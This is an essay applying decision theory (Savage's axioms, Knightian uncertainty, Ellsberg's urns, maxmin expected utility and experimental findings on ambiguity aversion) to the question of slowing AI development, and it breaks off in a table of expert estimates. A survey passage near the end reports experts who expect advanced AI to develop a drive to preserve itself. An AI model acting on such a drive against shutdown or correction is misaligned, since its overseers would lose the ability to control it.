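# Ambiguity aversion and precaution as reasons to slow AI

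## What does it mean not to know the odds, and what would justify slowing AI?

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options with known probabilities over similar options with unknown ones. Precaution means guarding against a serious harm before anyone can show that it will happen. Both ideas bear on whether governments should slow the development of the most capable AI systems when nobody can say with authority how dangerous those systems are.

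In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), Labow reported that 64% of US adults think AI in their country is developing too quickly. Researchers who try to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe reach very different numbers. Some people take that disagreement as a reason to go slowly. Others reply that ignorance is not a reason for anything, and that we should make a best estimate and act on it. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have argued over versions of these two views for about a century, mostly without AI in mind.

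### Expected utility

Under the standard theory of rational choice, a person should choose the option with the highest expected utility. Utility measures how much an outcome matters to the person choosing, and an option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a bet wins $100 with probability 1/4 and loses $20 otherwise. On average it yields (1/4 × 100) − (3/4 × 20) = $10, so someone who cares only about average winnings should take it. Few people care only about that, since losing $20 hurts more when it is their last $20. Theorists therefore average utility instead of money.

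A person's utilities can be worked out from how she compares lotteries with sure outcomes. This method goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates it with someone choosing a holiday, who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We assign Cardiff a utility of 1 and Amsterdam a utility of 0. We then offer her either a sure trip to Bangkok or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until she has no preference. If that happens when the chance is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4.

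The recipe needs lotteries with stated chances, and life seldom supplies them. The statistician Leonard Savage found a way around this in 1954. Savage described a choice using states of the world (it rains, it stays dry), outcomes, and acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every state. Probabilities appear nowhere in the description. They come out of the person's preferences. If she would rather stake a prize on heads than stake the same prize on tails, she must think heads more likely. Savage extended this reasoning to every event whatever, and proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms chooses exactly as if she held one definite probability for each state and ranked each act *f* by

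U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) × P(s),

where f(s) is the outcome of the act in state s, u is its utility and P(s) is the probability of the state.

One of those axioms, the sure-thing principle, has caused most of the trouble since. When two options lead to the same outcome in some state, a rational person ignores that state in comparing them. A buyer choosing between two insurance policies that pay the same after a flood should look only at what they pay after a fire. That is hard to quarrel with, yet the consequence of accepting Savage's axioms as requirements of rationality is large. A rational person then never acts as if the odds were unknown. She may feel unsure, and her number may rest on very little, but she will treat a 10% guess about AI exactly as she treats one ticket in a lottery of ten. Unknown odds give her no reason for caution beyond whatever the 10% already gives her. (The axioms do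 not settle where the 10% should come from. Two people can both satisfy them, look at the same evidence, and hold wildly different probabilities.)

### Risk, ambiguity, ignorance and deep uncertainty

Savage's view leaves out a distinction that economists had drawn a generation earlier. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure. A fire insurer doesn't know whose house will burn next year, but knows from past records roughly what share of houses will. Knight used "uncertainty" for the kind that nobody can measure, usually, he thought, because the situation is too unusual for there to be a record of similar cases. Many economists still call this Knightian uncertainty, but decision theorists more often call it ambiguity. That term covers any case where people can list the outcomes but do not know their probabilities, or know them only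 within a range. Someone who opens the first restaurant in a remote village can list what may happen (it thrives, barely survives or closes) but has no record from which to estimate the odds.

The line between risk and ambiguity is blurry. Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, treated the difference as a matter of degree. Roulette was not uncertain at all in Keynes's sense, life expectancy only slightly so, and the weather moderately so. Keynes put the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years and the obsolescence of a new invention at the far end, writing of them that "we simply do not know."

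Ambiguity still requires that somebody can list the possible outcomes, and sometimes nobody can. A couple expecting their first child can list the expense and the lost sleep, but what changes their lives most may be something they could not have listed. This is ignorance of the outcomes themselves. Knight mentioned it almost as an afterthought, as events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment.

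Deep uncertainty is messier still, because it involves several people. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research institute RAND, applies the term to cases where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the results. The DMDU Society, a professional association for people who study such decisions, also includes disagreement over which consequences to consider. For example, siblings deciding whether their father should move into a care home might disagree about what causes his falls, how likely the next one is, whether loneliness belongs in the discussion, and how much safety to give up for his independence. Averaging their probabilities would not help much, since they are not estimating the same thing. For such cases, RAND recommends policies that do tolerably well across many possible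 futures and that people can revise as they learn.

In these passages, neither Knight nor Keynes argues for caution when the odds are unknown. Knight held that when a person faces a single, isolated case, it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable. The person turns an opinion into something like "so many successes in so many trials" and feels about it as about any other odds. Knight drew the distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty to develop a theory of profit. He thought an intelligent person might really treat a decision as isolated only when it staked a whole fortune or a life, which is close to the case of an AI catastrophe. Keynes observed that the need to act compels people to behave as if they had multiplied every prospect by its probability and added up the results. He thought this a pretence, but that criticism does not supply a better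 rule.

Not knowing the odds is a reason to slow AI only if a rational person may (or must) treat unknown odds differently from known ones.

### A range in place of a number

People who want to treat unknown odds differently from known ones usually represent them with a set of priors. A prior is a probability assignment that a person starts from, and the set contains every assignment that the evidence leaves open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member holds one precise opinion and only the committee as a whole represents what the person believes.

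The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory has a mountaineer who must decide whether to attempt a dangerous summit. She may have weather statistics for the region, but she also has to ask how good the data are and whether they apply to today. Let some invented numbers fill in the rest. She cannot narrow the chance of a storm beyond "somewhere from 10% to 40%". A climb in good weather is worth 10 to her, a climb into a storm −20, and a day in the valley 0. If the chance of a storm is p, climbing has an expected utility of

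10 × (1 − p) − 20 × p = 10 − 30p.

The committee member who puts the chance at 10% calculates an expected value of 7 and votes to climb, while the member who puts it at 40% calculates −2 and votes to stay. The committee splits because the break-even chance, one in three, lies within her range.

On Savage's view, a person who doesn't know the odds should still pick a probability. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argued that someone with a definite probability for every hypothesis is not "giving evidence its due". It is hard to say, in the entry's example, why the chance that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080 should be 0.75 rather than 0.75001. Defenders of precise probabilities reply that only human limits keep people from finding an exact number, and that someone with more computing power and a clearer view of her own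 mind would find hers. Their opponents think that even a perfect reasoner may have no exact probability, and perhaps shouldn't have one, when the evidence is thin.

Which side is right affects how the mountaineer should decide. If her degree of belief is really 25% and she merely has trouble identifying it by introspection, she should choose whatever is best at 25%, which is climbing, with an expected utility of 2.5. Special rules for unknown odds apply to her only if her range accurately describes what the evidence supports.

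Ambiguity aversion is different from risk aversion, which concerns known probabilities and is much less controversial. Plenty of people would take a sure $50 over a fair coin flip for $100, and expected utility theory can easily explain why. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, $50 a utility of 7 and $100 a utility of 10, the flip has an expected utility of only 5. If the choice is instead between the coin flip and a bet, also for $100, on a tennis match between two players the person has never heard of, someone averse to ambiguity would choose the coin flip whichever player the bet was on. The utilities of the prizes can't explain this preference, because both options have the same prizes. Daniel Ellsberg made such preferences famous in 1961 with bets on urns of coloured balls.

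People who discuss AI often treat the two attitudes as one. Someone might put the chance of catastrophe at exactly 5%, think catastrophe bad enough, and believe that slowing down would cut the chance substantially. That person can want slower AI on expected-utility grounds alone, without any unknown odds. Ambiguity aversion is an additional reason, and it matters mainly to people in the mountaineer's position, whose range of probabilities straddles the break-even point.

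### Which policies count as slowing AI

Slowing AI means adopting any policy that makes the most capable AI systems arrive later than they otherwise would. A rule that developers must test a model before release counts if the testing delays the release, even by a few weeks. *Advanced AI governance*, a review of the literature, lists licensing regimes and both temporary and permanent pauses among existing proposals.

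Several proposals make the slowdown conditional. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty that sets a threshold for compute, the computing power used to build a model. Development above the threshold would need rigorous oversight, with audits of the models, information security and the developer's governance. An international network of AI Safety Institutes would oversee the audits, and development could continue unless the network found the risks unacceptable and paused it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) covers the strictest option, a worldwide halt to advances in AI capabilities. Governments would enforce the halt mainly through advanced chips, by limiting access to them, monitoring what they run, or shutting them off. The same measures could enforce a narrower ban on particular dangerous activities.

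People who favour these measures do not usually argue from ambiguity aversion. The basic argument of *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is that safety work takes time, even if AI systems do most of it, and that developers need enough time for it at each stage before moving to the next. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* calls for tools that slow progress through the most critical stretches and that governments can adjust as evidence comes in. Both arguments depend on what people could do with the extra time, so someone with definite probabilities could accept either.

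The choice of policy also matters to the theory, because a consideration strong enough to support three months of testing may be far too weak to support a permanent ban, which sacrifices more and rules out more options. Similarly, besides climbing or staying, the mountaineer could wait until noon for a better forecast. A respondent who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast has not yet chosen among policies for slowing it.

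### Explaining, permitting and requiring

If ambiguity aversion is behind the public's wish for slower AI, that may only explain the wish. An explanation of a preference leaves open whether the preference is a mistake. Psychologists can explain why two equal lines look unequal in an optical illusion, for example, but their explanation doesn't show that the lines are unequal.

A theory of rational choice permits a preference if a rational person may hold it. Another rational person with the same evidence may hold the opposite preference. A theory requires a preference if anyone who shares the evidence and values but lacks the preference is making an error. Decision theory supports the wish to slow AI if it permits or requires that wish, in the weaker or stronger sense. Why people have the wish is a question for psychologists and pollsters.

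Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, gave this difference something close to a mathematical form. They call a choice objectively rational if the chooser can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince the chooser that it is wrong. "Objective" here refers to agreement between people, not truth. In their model, choosing one option over another is objectively rational when its expected utility is at least as high as the other's under every prior in the set. It is subjectively rational when its lowest expected utility across the set is at least as high as the other's lowest. This worst-case rule is called maxmin expected utility.

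If the storm risk is between 10% and 40%, climbing is better under some priors and staying is better under others, so nobody can prove to the mountaineer that either choice is wrong. She stays because the lowest value for staying is 0, while the lowest for climbing is −2. If the range were 10–30%, climbing would be worth at least 1 under every prior, and staying would be a mistake by her own values. If it were 50–60%, climbing would be worse than staying under every prior, so staying would be required of anyone who shared her evidence and values.

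This permission is weaker than it may sound. To reach the worst-case rule, Gilboa and colleagues need an axiom they call Caution, under which the chooser sides with a certain option over an uncertain one unless there is a compelling case for the uncertain one. They describe the axiom as demanding, and they acknowledge the common complaint that judging an option by its worst expected utility is unreasonable. Without Caution, the chooser may use a smaller set of priors, or even a single prior from the original set. A second climber who settles on 20%, computes a value of 4 and climbs is then as consistent as the one who stays behind.

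The argument from the mountain case is harder to apply to AI policy for two reasons. First, Caution favours only options whose value is certain, like the valley, which is worth exactly 0 whatever the weather. Slowing AI has uncertain consequences. Second, a law binds more and less cautious people alike. Permission is enough to defend a voter who wants slower AI against the charge of irrationality, but it gives that voter no argument against a neighbour who has seen the same evidence and prefers speed. To persuade the neighbour, the voter would have to show that slowing AI is better on every probability the evidence leaves open, or give some reason why the more cautious of the two should decide for both.

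## Is it rational to prefer known odds to unknown ones?

Savage's axioms rule out the mountaineer's kind of caution, in which unknown odds count as worse than known ones. The most famous challenge to those axioms is a set of imaginary bets on coloured balls.

### Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg asked readers to imagine two urns, each holding 100 balls, each red or black. The known urn has 50 of each colour. The unknown urn could have any number of red balls from 0 to 100. A bet on a colour pays $100 if a ball of that colour is drawn and nothing if it isn't.

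Most people do not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but they do care which urn they draw from. Offered a bet on red, most would rather draw from the known urn. Offered a bet on black, most would again rather draw from the known urn. (A small minority prefers the unknown urn both times, and some people are indifferent throughout.)

No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn fits the majority's choices. Call that probability r. People who prefer the known urn for a bet on red must think r is less than 1/2. If they also prefer it for a bet on black, they must think 1 − r is less than 1/2, which makes r more than 1/2. Risk aversion doesn't explain these choices, since the prizes are the same throughout.

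Knight considered nearly the same comparison forty years earlier and thought that a person who did not know the proportion would have to act as if the chances were equal. Ellsberg's respondents did not feel they had to. If they first saw a sample of two balls from the unknown urn, one red and one black, they liked that urn a little more but would still pay much less to bet on it than on the known one. Many still chose the known urn for a bet on red when it held only 49 red balls and 51 black. They would accept a slightly lower chance of winning to know what the chance was, but they switched urns once the known odds got bad enough.

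A single urn makes the conflict with Savage more direct. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion, and there are four bets.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (unknown share of 60) | Yellow (rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People usually prefer red to black, and black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow. If R, B and Y are the chances of the three colours, the first preference means that R > B, and the second means that B + Y > R + Y. Subtracting Y from both sides leaves B > R.

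These preferences violate the sure-thing principle, which says that a choice between two bets should not depend on outcomes where both pay the same. If the ball is yellow, the bets on red and on black both pay nothing, and the bets on red-or-yellow and on black-or-yellow both pay $100. Without the yellow column, the two comparisons are identical, so anyone who prefers red to black should also prefer red-or-yellow to black-or-yellow.

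People who choose otherwise can reply that the $100 on yellow matters because it changes which option has known odds, even though it is added to both. Without it, the bet on red has exactly 30 winning balls, and the bet on black has anywhere from 0 to 60. With it, the bet on red-or-yellow has anywhere from 30 to 90, and the bet on black-or-yellow has exactly 60. Savage and Ellsberg disagree about whether a rational person may care about this change.

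### What people do when the money is real

Ellsberg gathered these answers informally, but later experiments with similar bets mostly found the same thing. In *Off the charts*, L'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2018) tested almost 3,000 students in 30 countries and found ambiguity aversion in every country when students stood to gain, but much weaker aversion when they stood to lose. An AI catastrophe is a loss, so Ellsberg's bets, which offered gains, may be the wrong ones to reason from.

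Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015), in *Ambiguity attitudes*, surveyed the experimental work and found mixed results on the psychological mechanisms and on how closely these attitudes correlate with behaviour outside the laboratory. The experiments do suggest a fourfold pattern: people avoid ambiguity about likely gains and unlikely losses, and seek it about unlikely gains and likely losses. Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, found the same pattern using bets on stock indices. For example, a patient may dislike hearing that nobody knows the exact failure rate of an operation that seldom fails, but find hope in the same uncertainty if the operation usually fails.

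Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, tested all four cases with one design and 501 participants. Each participant started with €20 and faced only one kind of bet. An assistant had blindly filled the unknown bag with 100 chips, using two colours for bets with even odds and up to ten for those with a 10% chance. Participants picked a personal colour before they knew what it was for. If a chip of that colour came out of the unknown bag, they won €20 or, in the loss treatments, lost €20.

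Participants first chose between a bag with unknown odds and a bag with the matching known odds. They then made nine more choices in which the known odds varied, so the researchers could work out what known chance each person considered equivalent to the unknown one. The researchers counted people as neutral toward ambiguity if that chance equaled the matching odds.

| Bet | Chose the unknown bag (everyone) | Counted as neutral | Chose the unknown bag (non-neutral people only) |
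|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | 39% | 63% | 4 of 26 |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | 48% | 78% | 11 of 17 |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | 58% | 70% | 15 of 21 |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | 63% | 67% | 7 of 25 |

*Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) describes both phenomena as ubiquitous in the real world. That is hard to accept for ambiguity aversion, since most participants in every row of the table were close to neutral. The other participants clearly show the fourfold pattern, though the groups are tiny.

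At the median, these non-neutral people treated an unknown 50% chance as equivalent to a known 43% chance, and an unknown 10% chance as equivalent to a known 15% chance, for both wins and losses. Their four seemingly separate attitudes may therefore be one habit, which is to somewhat underrate a vague even chance and overrate a vague small one. Overrating a small chance is cautious when the chance is of losing money, but it looks like wishful thinking when the chance is of winning.

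The last row matters most for AI, but its evidence is mixed. Only 7 of the 25 non-neutral participants chose the unknown bag, which fits the pattern. But 46 of all 73 participants chose it, so 39 of the 48 "neutral" ones must have done so. Indifferent people should have split about evenly, as the neutral participants did for the 50% chance of winning (24 of 46 chose the unknown bag). Many of the 48 probably preferred the unknown bag mildly, but the nine choices were too coarse to detect it. Kocher and colleagues list eight earlier studies that covered all four cases, five of which reported the full pattern. Some people are probably averse to ambiguity about unlikely losses, but the evidence is too mixed to rely on heavily.

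The claim that people do not avoid ambiguity when a loss is likely has better support. According to *Ambiguity attitudes, framing, and consistency*, only a minority of studies find ambiguity aversion for losses of moderate to high probability, and the rest find neutrality or a preference for the unknown option. Kocher and colleagues also offered a bet with a 90% chance of losing €10 and a 10% chance of winning €10, and 67% of participants preferred the bag with unknown odds. The nine further choices gave results in the same direction.

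Craig Fox and Amos Tversky found in 1995 that the aversion also depends on having something to compare with. People put a lower value on a bet with unknown odds when they see it beside one with known odds, but not when they see it alone, an effect Fox and Tversky called comparative ignorance. *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?* (Chen, 2024) describes one of their studies, which used bets on the future temperature in a familiar city and in an unfamiliar one with a similar climate. It also describes earlier work by Chip Heath and Tversky, in which people typically chose between betting on an event and betting on a chance device according to how much they felt they knew about the subject. These findings suggest that some apparent dislike of unknown odds is discomfort at feeling ignorant. An engineer and a retired schoolteacher could therefore hold the same wide range of probabilities for an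 AI catastrophe but feel differently about it because one feels better informed about AI.

### Optimists and pessimists about AI

Suppose an optimist puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10% and a pessimist puts it at about 50%, and both admit they are guessing. We will also assume for now that the odds would be better understood if AI were developed more slowly, though this is far from obvious.

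The fourfold pattern predicts that unknown odds will make the optimist more worried and the pessimist less worried. If the laboratory medians carried over, which is a generous assumption, the optimist would treat a vague 10% chance of catastrophe like a known 15%, and the pessimist would treat a vague 50% like a known 43%. The pessimist may still want AI slowed, since a 43% chance of catastrophe is appalling, but would want it despite the unknown odds.

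If ambiguity aversion explains any of the public's wish for slower AI, it should do so mainly among people who think a catastrophe is unlikely, rather than among the most alarmed.

Some optimists may not see the choice as one about losses. Someone who regards fast AI as a long shot at enormous benefits faces an unlikely gain, and on the same pattern should prefer the unknown odds and favour speed. Someone who expects AI to go well but sees a small chance of disaster faces a mixture of likely gain and unlikely loss. The nearest laboratory equivalent is another of Kocher and colleagues' bets, with a 90% chance of winning €10 and a 10% chance of losing €10. In the direct choice, 58% preferred the unknown bag, but in the nine further choices participants treated the unknown chance of losing as slightly worse than a known 10%. These results conflict, and both come from bets over small sums.

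It is also hard to imagine anyone recommending the fourfold pattern as a policy. People who followed it would avoid unknown odds when a loss is unlikely but prefer them when a loss is likely. Anyone who defends ambiguity aversion as rational has to say that people respond correctly to unlikely losses and wrongly to likely ones.

### Savage's principle and Raiffa's coin

Savage thought people accept the sure-thing principle more readily than almost any other principle of decision outside logic. To see why, suppose someone prefers a bet on red to a bet on black. If she learned that the ball was yellow, she would not care which bet she held. If she learned that it was not yellow, she would be glad to have chosen red. She has no reason to regret red either way, so not knowing whether the ball is yellow cannot be a reason to choose black. The same reasoning applies whether both bets pay $0 or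 $100 on a yellow ball.

Howard Raiffa, another of the founders of decision theory, went after the two-urn choices with a coin. In some of Raiffa's experiments, Ellsberg reports, students could choose the colour as well as the urn. They could then let a fair coin choose the colour. If the unknown urn's share of red balls is r, the chance of winning is

½ × r + ½ × (1 − r) = ½,

whatever r is. It may help to imagine that someone draws the ball first and hides it. Whatever colour it is, the coin has exactly an even chance of naming it. A person who is free to pick the colour can therefore turn the unknown urn into the known one at no cost, and has no reason to pay extra for the known urn.

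A similar argument using the three-colour urn seems to show that the usual choices are contradictory. It involves two packages, each of which begins with a coin toss.

- Package A gives the bet on red if the coin lands heads and the bet on black-or-yellow if it lands tails.
- Package B gives the bet on black if the coin lands heads and the bet on red-or-yellow if it lands tails.

Someone with the usual preferences likes A's bet better on both heads and tails, so it seems that she should prefer A. If the ball is red, A wins only on heads and B only on tails. If it is black, A wins only on tails and B only on heads. If it is yellow, both win only on tails. Each package therefore has a chance of exactly one half of winning whatever the ball's colour, so she would be preferring one of two packages that offer the same thing.

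She does have a way out. The bet on black is good if the urn holds many black balls, and the bet on red-or-yellow is good if it holds many yellow ones. Each has unknown odds, but joining them with a coin cancels the two unknowns. She can say that she dislikes ambiguity in the whole package she ends up with, and that package B has none. She then has to reject the step from "better on heads and better on tails" to "better". That step is the sure-thing principle again, with a coin toss in place of the yellow ball. The three-colour trick will therefore persuade mainly people who already agreed with Savage. (What she would do after the coin has landed is a different question, about sequences of choices.)

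The coin argument is harder to dismiss in the two-urn case because it needs no such step, only the arithmetic above and the freedom to choose a colour. I would not know how to defend someone who had that freedom, understood the argument and still paid extra for the known urn.

Tossing a coin helps much less with AI. It works for the urn because whatever makes red a bad bet makes black a good one. The mountaineer has no such opposite bet. If she tosses a coin between climbing, worth 10 − 30p at a storm risk of p, and staying, worth 0, the toss is worth 5 − 15p. With p between 10% and 40%, its value ranges from 3.5 to −1. The toss halves the range but doesn't eliminate it. A society choosing how fast to develop AI is in the same position, because nobody sells insurance that pays well in exactly those cases where fast AI turns out badly.

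### Is the preference a mistake?

Some critics attribute ambiguity-averse choices to faulty reasoning instead of arguing from the axioms. Yoram Halevy's 2007 experiment, which may support them, compared bets on unknown urns with compound lotteries, in which one random draw sets the odds of another. Suppose an expert says that the chance of a catastrophe is either 2% or 18%, and that a fair coin decides which. Simple arithmetic gives an overall chance of 10%. As Chen summarises the results, people who were indifferent to ambiguity could usually do this sort of reduction, while people who were sensitive to it almost always failed. Both groups were given all the odds in the compound lotteries, so missing information can't explain the failure. This suggests that for many people ambiguity aversion is linked to difficulty combining probabilities, though it doesn't show that everyone who avoids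 unknown odds is making that error.

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that people make these choices by misapplying a good habit. Outside the laboratory, the person who offers a bet often knows more about it than the person who takes it, and may even have arranged the odds. A buyer who knows little about engines is right to be wary of a stranger's used car. People bring this wariness into the experiment, where the unknown urn looks like something a clever opponent would have rigged. Ellsberg had noticed the same suspicion, and imagined a subject asking how the experimenter might be trying to trick him.

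Chen tested the idea by removing the opponent. In 16 sessions in Zurich, 418 participants each chose one of two symbols, such as a heart and a smiley face, to send to the others. This choice did not affect their own winnings. Each could then bet either on a fair coin or on which symbol most of the other participants had sent. Nobody, including the experimenter, knew the answer in advance. In 14 of the 16 sessions, more participants bet on the symbols than on the coin, the reverse of the usual result. Chen found the same preference in another experiment, in which people were rewarded for choosing the right bet and a ball was drawn from a virtual urn filled with the symbols.

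Chen may have done more than remove the opponent. Participants tended to bet on the symbol they had sent. If they assumed that other people think as they do, they believed their odds were better than even, and preferring those odds to a coin's would be weak evidence of how they view ambiguity. Chen acknowledges this possibility. Chen also discusses an experiment in which Jörg Oechssler and Alex Roomets filled an urn by letting balls bounce down a board of nails that volunteers had hammered in without knowing why. Most subjects still avoided the unknown urn, at about the usual rate. In Kocher and colleagues' experiment, too, nobody could have rigged the bag against a participant's privately chosen colour, and 61% still preferred the known bag when they had an even chance of winning. Suspicion probably accounts for only some of the aversion.

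### Ellsberg's defence

Ellsberg reported that people break Savage's axioms, and he also asked them to reconsider their choices. Some, like the economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson, obeyed the axioms from the start. Others broke them cheerfully. Raiffa was tempted to break them and felt guilty about it. A number of people who had believed in the axioms, including Savage himself, were dismayed to find that they still wanted to break the sure-thing principle after working through the conflict. Ellsberg admitted that he was reluctant to test Savage again. By Chen's account, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky later found that 80% of subjects remained averse to ambiguity even after hearing about the paradox.

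People can reflect on a mistake and go on making it, so keeping these choices after reflection does not settle whether they are rational. But it does suggest that they are subjectively rational in Gilboa and colleagues' sense, since nobody could talk these people out of them, and Savage's own argument did not persuade even him, at least on that occasion.

Ellsberg also described what these people might be doing. Give $100 a utility of 6 and nothing a utility of 0, and suppose that the chooser's best guess is that the three colours are equally likely. The bet on red is then worth 2 for certain. The bet on black is also worth 2 on the best guess, but could be worth as little as 0 if the urn has no black balls. A chooser who gives the best guess a weight of 1/4 and the worst case a weight of 3/4 values the bet on black at 0.5 and takes red. By the same calculation, red-or-yellow is worth 2.5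 and black-or-yellow 4. If a sample from the urn raises her confidence and the best guess gets a weight of 3/4, black rises to 1.5 and red-or-yellow to 3.5. (With no weight on the best guess at all, the rule becomes maxmin expected utility.)

A follower of Savage will object that Ellsberg's imagined chooser is counting the bad possibilities twice, because her best guess already gives them the weight she thinks they deserve. She answers that she knows how little her best guess is based on. She would act on it if little were at stake, but when the stakes are serious she also wants to know how badly she might do if it is wrong. She is choosing an option whose value depends less on a number she doesn't trust, without assuming that the worst will happen.

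Preferring known odds is reasonable, but Ellsberg himself pointed out a drawback. The rule favours familiar courses of action over innovations, sometimes even when the familiar course is very risky, because its risks are better known. He added that confidence in the familiar can be self-deceptive. Readers will disagree about whether this counts for or against the rule. Applied to AI, the rule would favour whichever policy has the better-understood consequences, and continuing at the present pace is not familiar in the relevant sense if each year brings systems that nobody has seen before.

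Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler have a more basic objection to Savage's view. The axioms do not settle where a probability should come from, so someone can satisfy them all even if she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% because that was the first number to come to mind. They argue that if she has no grounds for choosing 5% over 15%, acting on 5% is no more rational than admitting that she doesn't know. Their opponents Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede in *Rejoinder* (2009) that the standard approach does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them, and they credit Gilboa and Schmeidler with helping to expose this gap.

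One of Savage's axioms is also a weak point, because it requires a person to rank every pair of options or be exactly indifferent between them. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen, 2024) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called this requirement "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. The paper proposes a weaker standard, on which a person prefers one option to another only if it has both the higher best-case and the higher worst-case expected utility. For the mountaineer, climbing is worth 7 at best and −2 at worst, against 0 in the valley. Climbing has the better best case but the worse worst case, so on this standard she has no preference and must decide some other way.

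These arguments weaken Savage's case. If a person has no basis for a single probability, it is hard to see why she must behave as though she had one. But the arguments do not show that she should be cautious. She can admit ignorance and still hope for the best, and Ellsberg allowed that some people will look at the most favourable reasonable odds instead of the least favourable. So preferring known odds seems to be permitted, at least where flipping a coin cannot remove the ambiguity, but not required.

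### When the other side really does know more

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that wariness of better-informed opponents is sensible in ordinary life but misplaced in experiments with urns. AI development looks more like ordinary life, because developers test their models before the public sees them, decide much of what to publish, and earn money by going ahead. If Al-Najjar and Weinstein's explanation of the experiments is right, a member of the public who is wary of AI companies may be responding sensibly.

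That would be a point in favour of caution, but not in favour of ambiguity aversion. Chen cites work by Stephen Morris showing that people with perfectly definite probabilities should also avoid bets against the better informed. Suppose a buyer thinks that 20% of used cars are faulty. At the asking price, every owner of a faulty car is willing to sell, but only a quarter of the owners of sound cars are. Among cars for sale at that price, the faulty share is

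0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 50%.

The buyer walks away because the offer itself is bad news. At no point does the buyer need a range of probabilities.

The comparison with a car seller only partly fits AI developers, because the seller gets rid of a faulty car, whereas a developer would suffer the effects of a catastrophe too. A developer's decision to go ahead is mildly reassuring if the developer would stop on discovering a serious danger, but it is no evidence either way if competition would drive the developer on regardless. Silence about test results is stronger evidence. Developers have good reason to publish reassuring results, so when they withhold results they could easily publish, outsiders may reasonably suspect that the results are not reassuring. Trade secrets and security also give developers innocent reasons for silence, which weakens the inference without removing it.

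Developers may know how a model behaved in last month's tests, but they do not know the chance that systems nobody has built yet will cause a catastrophe. Like the public, they have to guess, even if they guess from a better position.

The difference matters for policy because the two kinds of caution should end at different times. Someone who distrusts developers has reason to want a delay until independent auditors have reported. A good report should satisfy that person, but someone who dislikes unknown odds may fully believe it and still want to wait.

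## How uncertain is the chance of an AI catastrophe?

Ambiguity aversion can be a reason to slow AI only if the odds of an AI catastrophe are unknown. Disagreement about the odds is not enough to show this, since people also disagree widely about their chances of winning a lottery, which anyone can look up. The relevant questions are whether informed people with the same evidence still give very different odds, and whether anything could show which of them is right.

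### What experts estimate

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, using several wordings of the question about disaster. One wording asked how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%. The researchers answered before AI systems had many of their current abilities.

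Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

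The least worried experts were also the least familiar with AI safety research, and Field concludes that communication should start with basic concepts. That might change some minds, but people who already worry have more reason to read about the subject, so their concern may have come before their knowledge. The sample is also weak, because only 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the roughly ten safety researchers who responded came from a fellowship programme that Field belonged to.

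Newer estimates come from panels, AI systems and individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the answers a panel of AI experts gave between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the median forecast of four leading AI models. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks, including AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

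Three researchers have attracted attention with their own estimates. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes a post by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave an estimate in TIME (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, 2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) mentions a reported estimate by Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

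| Who | Event | By when | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | 5% |
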